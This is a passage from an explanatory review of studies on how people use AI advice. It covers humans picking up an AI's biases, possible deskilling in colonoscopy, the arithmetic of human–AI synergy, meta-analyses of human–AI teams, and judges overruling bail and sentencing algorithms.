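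Being surer of an answer is also different from thinking that you know more. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, and suggest that AI has a similar effect. *Mind or Machine?* casts some doubt on this, because in its two experiments people who used a search engine came to think more highly of their own knowledge, but people who found information with a digital agent did not. Perhaps people remember more easily that an answer came from someone else when they had to ask for it in conversation. Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants only how confident they were about each answer, so those with AI could have been confident in the AI without being any more confident in themselves.

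### Repeating an AI's mistakes after the advice stops

A person who learns a wrong rule from an adviser may go on making mistakes after the advice stops. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The others had the opposite rule.

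The simulated AI was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40 per cent dark cells. For participants with the first rule, these samples were negative, but the AI labelled them positive. In the second experiment, 199 people judged 60 samples with or without the AI, then everyone judged 25 more alone. In the third, all 197 participants worked both with and without it, in different orders. The table shows how often participants got the 40 per cent samples wrong.

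| Experiment | Order of work | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI made several times as many of these errors as people who had never used it, even after the advice stopped. Practising alone first did not protect them, although it showed that they could do the task. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to protect them either, since about 80 per cent of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some.

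Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start concentrating again once the AI is gone, or that they may have learned a new rule from it. The errors fit the second explanation better. Samples with 60 per cent dark cells were just as close to the dividing line, but people who had worked with the AI got only 1 or 2 per cent of them wrong in the second phase. Poor concentration should have caused mistakes on both kinds of sample. Some participants seem to have started counting samples as positive at a lower proportion of dark cells.

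Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells provide another test, because the original rule does not cover them. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had worked alone. In the third, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 that way, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it.

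The unaided trials came straight after the advice, so the experiments can't show how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found the bias again, though warnings weakened it. They also cite a case study in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Learning from the model this way can be useful if its predictions are good.

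Neither paper tested a human adviser. A senior doctor who always misread the same kind of sample might well teach the mistake to trainees, who might be even less likely to question it than if it came from an algorithm.

### Learning bias from AI and from people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared AI with human advisers. Participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but the first 50 participants called 53 per cent of all the sets sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those judgments, and it classified 65 per cent as sad.

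The program exaggerated the bias because people's judgments were inconsistent. If a program cannot find a pattern in its training data, it makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it called every set of faces sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with 3 per cent of the answers changed, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

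New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Over time their first answers became more biased too. They called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad before they saw any of the program's answers, and 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave each first answer before seeing the program's answer to the same set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

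Other participants saw answers from people who had been shown the first group's judgments. To separate the effect of the adviser's supposed identity from the effect of its answers, Glickman and Sharot told one group that the program's answers came from a person, and another that people's answers came from an AI. Each group had 50 participants. The table shows the average rise in "sad" judgments from their starting level, and how often people changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

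| Real source of the answers | Source label | Rise in "sad" judgments | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 points | 11% |

People were two to three times as likely to change their answer when they thought the adviser was an AI. Whether the answers really came from an AI or from people affected the bias they learned more than how the answers were labelled, though the label's effect grew over time. The rise in bias among people who saw human answers and knew it was small enough to be due to chance.

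People may still learn bias from each other. The human advisers called only about 55 per cent of the sets sad, so there was much less bias to learn. The group that thought the program was a person gives a better idea of what a more biased human adviser would do. Its members became significantly more biased, but by less than those who knew they were dealing with an AI. Part of the effect therefore comes from receiving consistently biased advice, whatever its source, and part from believing that the adviser is a machine.

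People can learn good judgment from an adviser in the same way. In a second experiment, which had no human adviser, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling right. After working with an algorithm that was always right, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After working with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to their starting performance, people were influenced equally by the two algorithms, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

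A third experiment used pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Participants were asked to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. The experiment didn't test whether photographs chosen by a human editor, with the same number of white men, would have had the same effect.

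### Losing a skill, or never learning it

A person can also get worse at a task because she no longer does all of it herself. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined records from before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The study included only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI.

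In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall this large could mean that doctors missed growths that later became cancer.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they had no comparison group that never used it. Detection may already have been falling, or it may vary with the season. The patients may also have changed. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for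 these differences, but they could not adjust for everything. The confidence interval also appears to treat the 1,443 examinations as independent, which makes it too narrow if results differed much between the 19 doctors.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. She might instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark something, and so searched less carefully when it was off. A reminder to search could then restore her performance quickly, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study also didn't test whether help from a person has the same effect. A hospital could check whether doctors who usually work with a second observer also find fewer growths when they work alone.

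The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling, but other research on colonoscopy is mixed. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues calls its result, described as *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of experience, which lets researchers plan their measurements in advance instead of relying on past records.

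Trainees who always work with AI have no earlier skill to lose, but they may never learn to manage without it. Because they have no earlier performance to use as a baseline, researchers need to compare them with trainees who learned in the usual way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. An AI that points out growths can teach a beginner what to look for, much as Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in their ability could easily explain the result.

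A decline in unaided performance can also be an acceptable price for better performance with AI. Suppose a system raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, but regular use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. If a share s of examinations take place without it, the average change is

4(1 − s) − 6s = 4 − 10s

The hospital finds more adenomas overall as long as fewer than 40 per cent of examinations are done without AI. If the system is off for one examination in ten, the average gain is 3 points. A hospital that seldom works without AI could sensibly accept the loss, though it would need a plan for days when the system fails.

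The Polish results do not clearly fit this description. Many trials have found that AI increases detection, but according to a media release on Scimex, detection with AI in these centres was not significantly higher than before. If the system brings no gain, nothing offsets the worse performance without it. The calculation also assumes that skill matters only when the AI is off. Doctors also need skill when it is on, to find the growths the system misses and decide whether those it marks are real.

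## When a person with an algorithm does better than either alone

Researchers call it human augmentation when a person does better with an algorithm than without it, as when a doctor finds more growths with the help of a detection system. Human–AI synergy is a higher standard, because the person and the algorithm together must also do better than the algorithm would alone.

Augmentation is the right standard when a person has to make the decision. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, a court only needs to know whether judges decide better with the algorithm than without it, even if the algorithm would be more accurate alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that ethical or safety reasons can also rule out full automation. But where either could decide alone, an organisation that settles for augmentation may be paying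 people to make worse decisions than the algorithm would make without them.

### The condition for a gain

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. Working alone, the AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70.

If the person sees the AI's answers and never changes an answer they share, the result depends on the 30 cases where they disagree. If she accepts the AI's answer in half of the 20 cases where only it is right, and keeps her own in 80 per cent of the 10 cases where only she is right, she gets 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 right. This is augmentation, because she gets 8 more right than she would alone, but she still gets 2 fewer than the AI would alone.

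If we swap the 20 and the 10, the person alone gets 80 right and the AI gets 70. With the same habits, she now gets 60 + 5 + 16 = 81, just enough for synergy.

To state the condition in general, let A be the number of cases where only the AI is right and P the number where only the person is. Let r be the share of the A cases in which she accepts the AI's answer, and s the share of the P cases in which she keeps her own (the two measures of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues use). Then

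gain over the AI alone = sP − (1 − r)A

gain over the person alone = rA − (1 − s)P

Synergy requires both to be positive. She has to correct more of the AI's mistakes than she adds by rejecting its right answers, and she has to gain more from its good advice than she loses by following its bad advice. Rearranging the two conditions gives

(1 − s) / r < A / P < s / (1 − r)

For the person in the example to do better with the AI than either does alone, A / P must lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The ratio was 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Such a range exists only if r + s is greater than 1, meaning she accepts the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Someone who accepts it equally often whether it is right or wrong will never beat the better of the two. The table shows how people with other habits would do.

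| How the person handles disagreements | AI better (80 against 70) | Person better (80 against 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 50% of right advice, keeps 80% of her own right answers | 78 | 81 |
| Accepts 80% of right advice, keeps 50% of her own right answers | 81 | 78 |
| Accepts 50% of right advice, keeps 50% of her own right answers | 75 | 75 |
| Always picks the right answer of the two | 90 | 90 |

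The people in the first two rows are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. They differ only in whether they lean towards themselves or the AI, and each achieves synergy only when leaning towards whichever is more accurate alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's could not beat the better of the two by more than the smaller of A and P, which is 10 cases here.

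These totals weight every mistake equally. In the first example, the person corrects 8 of the AI's mistakes and adds 10 of her own. If the mistakes she corrects would do more than 1.25 times as much harm on average as those she adds, the combination is still the better choice. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth keeping a person who catches rare but disastrous errors even if the AI is more accurate on average.

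### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. They found 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes in total. Their measure, Hedges' g, is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A positive g means the combination of person and AI did better than whatever they compared it with.

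| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy where the human alone was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

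People usually did better with AI than without it. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a gain of 0.64 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 67 per cent of the time. But on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the augmentation figure is probably somewhat too high. They found no such signs for synergy. If researchers did prefer to publish gains, the true average for synergy would be even lower than −0.23.

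The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. People did better with the AI's help in both cases, but when the AI was better alone, they still did not match it. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

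Another explanation, illustrated by the worked example, is that people tend to give advice from any source too little weight. This could explain the pattern even if people who are better at the task are no better at judging advice. Someone who favours her own answers can do better with a weaker AI than either would alone, but worse with a stronger AI than that AI would alone, even if she is equally good at spotting mistakes in both. The pooled averages can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

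In decision tasks, which made up about 85 per cent of the effect sizes, participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI. A writer can supply the knowledge or the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each work out a complete answer and the person then picks one. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether there was a gain or a loss.

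Neither explaining the AI's answers nor stating its confidence made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on these features and study how people and AI divide the work instead. They also found that effects varied widely between experiments, far more than sampling error would produce.

### Hotel reviews and birds

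To illustrate their explanation, Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In one, people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine, and in the other they identified birds in photographs. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
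|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI helped people a great deal with the reviews, but they would have done better to copy all of its answers. People were better than the AI with the birds, and the two together did better than either alone.

Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI, preparing its answers so that each participant saw it get 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 3 of 10 items of two difficult kinds. The difficult birds were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers, and the difficult reviews were very short or had more than three exclamation marks. Everyone who worked with the AI heard that it was 90 per cent accurate.

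The results of 69 and 90 per cent appear to come from people who saw the AI's answers and, on the ten difficult items, a note about how often the AI was right about items of that kind. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better overall than people without AI in either task. On the woodpeckers they did worse than people without AI, while people who also saw the note did not. So people who were better than the AI at identifying birds still did not notice when to overrule it until somebody told them where it went wrong. This counts against the idea that skill at the task is enough.

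The notes made no significant difference on the difficult reviews, although they contained very useful information. In a yes-or-no task, doing the opposite of what an AI recommends is right 80 per cent of the time if the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten with notes would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87 per cent. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew the AI was probably wrong were still unsure whether to override it. The notes helped mainly because people relied on the AI more for the other reviews.

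In a third task, people working alone classified about 90 per cent of satellite images correctly, and neither the AI nor the notes significantly improved on that. An AI can help people this accurate only with the one case in ten they get wrong.

Each group had only about 25 people, and in the bird task the gain over people working alone was barely significant (p = 0.048). The two tasks illustrate the pattern in the pooled data but add little evidence for any explanation of it.

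### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger and colleagues argue that the average loss reflects the experiments as much as the people in them. Few of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave participants outcome feedback, and the typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants had little chance to learn which kinds of cases the AI got wrong.

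Berger and colleagues used the same 370 effect sizes to compare experimental conditions with and without feedback. The table shows average synergy with 95 per cent credible intervals (the range that probably contains the true average, according to their statistical model).

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
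| Conditions with explanations of the AI's answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

This could explain why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis, which averaged across conditions where they were associated with gains and others where they were associated with losses. An explanation shows what the AI based its answer on. A participant who also learns the correct answer can find out which reasons tend to lead to wrong answers. Without the correct answer, an explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

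The evidence for this account is weak. The average of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero, so explanations with feedback may not produce synergy. The difference between the two averages for explained answers is large (0.60), but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. None of the original researchers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better-matched partners. Berger and colleagues checked this by adjusting for other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But they describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

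Feedback also made no detectable difference in conditions without explanations, which is odd if learning is what matters. Perhaps people can't learn much from outcomes without some clue to connect them with. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case, people learned to side with a better AI only when the task offered informative signals. But most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which would understate what people could eventually achieve if they improved as they went along.

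Even if Berger and colleagues are right, the original average may be a fair guide to jobs in which people get no feedback on outcomes. A recruiter, for example, never learns how the candidates she turned down would have done.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Nearly all of these experiments predate today's chatbots, and most used older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort images into categories. Results may have improved towards the end of the period. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023.

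Later evidence did not support these hints. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled a mostly new set of experiments, all with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Average augmentation was 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), based on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight experiments with unusual results. The intervals for old and new synergy overlap a good deal, so the loss has not clearly grown, but it persists.

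The synergy figure rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments. In the others, the researchers did not report how well the AI did alone, so nobody can tell whether people improved on its work or made it worse. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest. Because all the pooled papers had been through peer review, which takes time, many of the researchers probably tested models that companies have since replaced.

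AI agents did most of the work for this review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues and a second AI from a different company each checked 30 papers at each stage. The second AI agreed with 90 per cent of the first decisions about which papers to keep and 83 per cent of the later ones, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small, and two AI systems can make the same mistake, but the new averages closely resemble those from the earlier review, which people compiled by hand.

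Again, AI helped people most where it was better than they were. It had a clear lead mainly on decision tasks, while people and AI did about equally well alone on creation tasks. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002), and so was dividing the work between person and AI (p = 0.005), which was also associated with greater synergy (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they present these associations as ideas for experiments, not as causes. A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, also found possible benefits that depended on the task, with considerable uncertainty.

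### What happens as the AI pulls ahead

As an AI improves, a person has fewer of its mistakes to correct and more good advice to reject. Suppose a person working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and keeps her answer in 80 per cent of the cases where only she is right. The table shows how many cases in 100 only she gets right, and how often she must accept the AI's answer when only the AI is right to match the accuracy of the AI alone. In the middle columns, her errors are independent of the AI's, so she is right in 70 per cent of the cases it gets wrong. In the last two columns, their errors overlap more, and she is right in only 35 per cent of those cases.

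| AI is right | Only she is right (independent errors) | Must accept | Only she is right (overlapping errors) | Must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 53% | 7 | 67% |
| 90% | 7 | 79% | 3.5 | 88% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 90% | 1.8 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 98% | 0.4 | 99% |

If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, the person can reject nearly half of the useful corrections from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time and still be as accurate as the AI alone. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the person can reject almost none, and even perfect judgement about when to follow it would add fewer than one correct decision per 100 cases.

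People and AI still make different mistakes on some tasks. Shi and colleagues collected judgements on 3,957 items that test whether someone can check an AI's work, such as whether an answer is factually correct or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people, which they used as the human judgement, was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Only the humans were right on 12.7 per cent of the items and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent. Human errors also overlapped less with each model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. However, the researchers deliberately picked tasks that models found hard, so one would expect a smaller potential gain where models do well.

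Seeing an AI's suggestions can make people's errors more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues showed some people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy was 36.7 per cent without the suggestions and 20.6 per cent with them. On items that Sonnet got right, human accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7 per cent), but the share of items on which only the humans were right fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. The comparison was observational, so the suggestions may not have caused the whole difference.

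Overlap between a person's information and an algorithm's also makes their agreement less informative. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 per cent. But if they rely on the same signs and always flag the same patients, the chance is still 6.5 per cent, and a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation would be far too confident.

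Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and modeled its effect on synergy. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate a quantity from a set of clues, and the AI improves by gathering more clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's advice than without it, and would beat the AI as long as she had a clue the AI lacked. If she instead treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, she counts the shared clues twice.

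For a person who double-counts the clues she shares with an AI, synergy is possible only within a certain range of AI ability. Suppose that what everyone knows beforehand is worth as much as the person's own clues. By the model's formulas, if she already has 25 per cent of the AI's clues, there is synergy until the AI has about 2.6 times as many clues as she does. If she has 45 per cent, that limit falls to about 1.5 times. At 60 per cent, the limit is 1.2 times, and the AI must also have at least 0.4 times as many clues as she does, because a weaker one makes her estimates worse than if she had worked alone. At 75 per cent or more there is no synergy, and the best choice is the person alone until the AI becomes better than she is, and the AI alone after that.

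This result is theoretical, and the exact limits depend on its assumptions. One assumption is that the person uses advice in the same way however good the AI becomes. If she learned to recognise which parts of the advice were new to her, she could improve on it for longer as the AI got better. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, which would reduce the overlap between what the AI and the person know. An AI trained this way might be a better partner even if it were less accurate alone than one trained to get as many answers right as possible.

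## Professionals who may overrule an algorithm

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a risk score and a recommendation. She may also read facts that the score leaves out, such as that he is homeless or has threatened a witness. She makes the final decision, and researchers call her freedom to depart from the algorithm's output "discretion". Many organisations keep discretion because they hope professionals will catch the algorithm's mistakes, but professionals can add more mistakes than they catch.

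### Private information and error

A professional may be right to overrule an algorithm because she has private information, which is relevant information that the algorithm does not use. She may also overrule it in error, because she misjudges the evidence or reacts to something that predicts nothing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, gives expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what only a judge can see. It lists a defendant's demeanour and the judge's own fatigue among the things that may mislead her.

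How often a judge overrules the algorithm does not show which of these is happening. She may also overrule it because she has a different goal. A judge who accepts every risk score but thinks the court jails too many people will release some defendants whom the algorithm would detain, and these releases are not prediction errors.

Decisions to release or detain defendants are hard to evaluate by their outcomes. There is a record if a released defendant commits a crime or misses his court date, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

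Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit a crime or miss court. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Nine of those 70 are among the 12. The judge jailed the other ten, so we don't know how many of them would have committed a crime or missed court if released. The algorithm's total could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 19, compared with the judge's 12, and we can't tell which did better.

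If the judge detained the ten because of something she saw in their files, they were probably more dangerous than released defendants with the same scores.

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release nearly everyone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) use these facts to estimate how many defendants would cause trouble if an algorithm decided whom to release. Suppose the algorithm would release everyone below a certain score. Among these defendants, one judge releases 80 per cent, of whom 12 per cent cause trouble, and another releases 90 per cent, of whom 14 per cent do. If the trend continues in a straight line, the rate would be 16 per cent for a judge who released them all, and therefore also for the algorithm.

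Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation for a range of cut-off scores, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off where both release the same share of defendants. A judge who overrules the algorithm only because she is more lenient will do exactly as well as it does, and she will do better only if she is better at telling who is risky. Without the random assignment, their data could show only that the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm was somewhere between 0 and 98 per cent.

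Another solution is to show judges the recommendation in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of mistake, which are releasing someone who then causes trouble and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved. The second kind is invisible. But because of the random assignment, both halves should contain the same share of people who would behave if released, so each extra one released means one fewer needless bail. Therefore

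change in mistakes = change in bad releases − change in good releases

Suppose each half has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, judges release 160 people who cause trouble and 590 who don't. With it, they release 150 who cause trouble and 600 who don't. They make 20 fewer mistakes with the recommendation, even though nobody knows how many they make in total.

### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

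Angelova and colleagues applied their method to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age and earlier convictions, and recommended detention for anyone with the top score on a six-point scale for the risk of a new offence. The judges usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

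The judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

Overall, the judges' discretion made decisions worse. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. But the other 10 per cent, roughly six judges, used their discretion to do better than the algorithm, achieving human–AI synergy.

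The better judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics and release rates, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and used the score in much the same way, so the difference between them seems to come from information outside the score. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings that pretrial officers had added to the report. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

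A court could not let only the best judges overrule the algorithm and make the rest follow it, because the estimates are precise enough to show what share of judges beat the algorithm but not to identify them reliably. The result also depends on judges pursuing the goal that the law gives them. A judge who cares mainly about violence might do badly on missed court dates without predicting badly. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for each kind of misconduct separately, which makes it less likely that different goals explain the result.

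### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The result looks quite different in a randomised trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history that many American courts use. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge did not see.

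| Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched about 70 per cent of the recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. Seeing a recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement does not reflect the algorithm's influence.

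Giving the judge the algorithm's recommendations also made no significant difference to the number of mistakes, and there is no sign that the judge became better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. But following the algorithm every time would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, mainly because more people who would have behaved without cash bail would have had it imposed on them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge.

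Judges did better than the algorithm in Wisconsin and most did worse in the mid-Atlantic city, but the algorithms, the judges and the tests all differed. In the city, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people. In Wisconsin, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of the cases where the judge did not see its advice, and judges imposed it in 25.2 per cent of them. Only about 5 per cent of all cases led to a new violent offence, so if the aim is to prevent violence, most of those recommendations would count as mistakes. The algorithm might rank defendants by risk quite well and still do badly on this test because it is too strict.

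A second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, should provide more evidence. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial's data to evaluate the tool and look for improvements.

### Sentencing and the treatment of young defendants

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing. For nonviolent crimes, the aim was to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off, whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative to prison, with people just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, but those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

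The scores therefore influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison got one. Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. The overall imprisonment rate for nonviolent crimes stayed the same, because longer sentences for people with high scores balanced shorter ones for people with low scores. If this shift put riskier people in prison, it should have reduced crime, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

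The way judges treated young defendants explains much of this. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of prison for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4 points.

These departures are not necessarily errors, because the judges may have known that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought he deserved another chance. A researcher who assumes that sentences reflect only a judge's predictions will mistake this mercy for bad forecasting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It matters less for bail, where judges have a single legal goal, though Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail the young affects bail decisions too.

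Some of the leniency is harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. In one of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, citizens followed negative predictions more often when they were about a stereotyped minority, but a later experiment with civil servants did not show this pattern.

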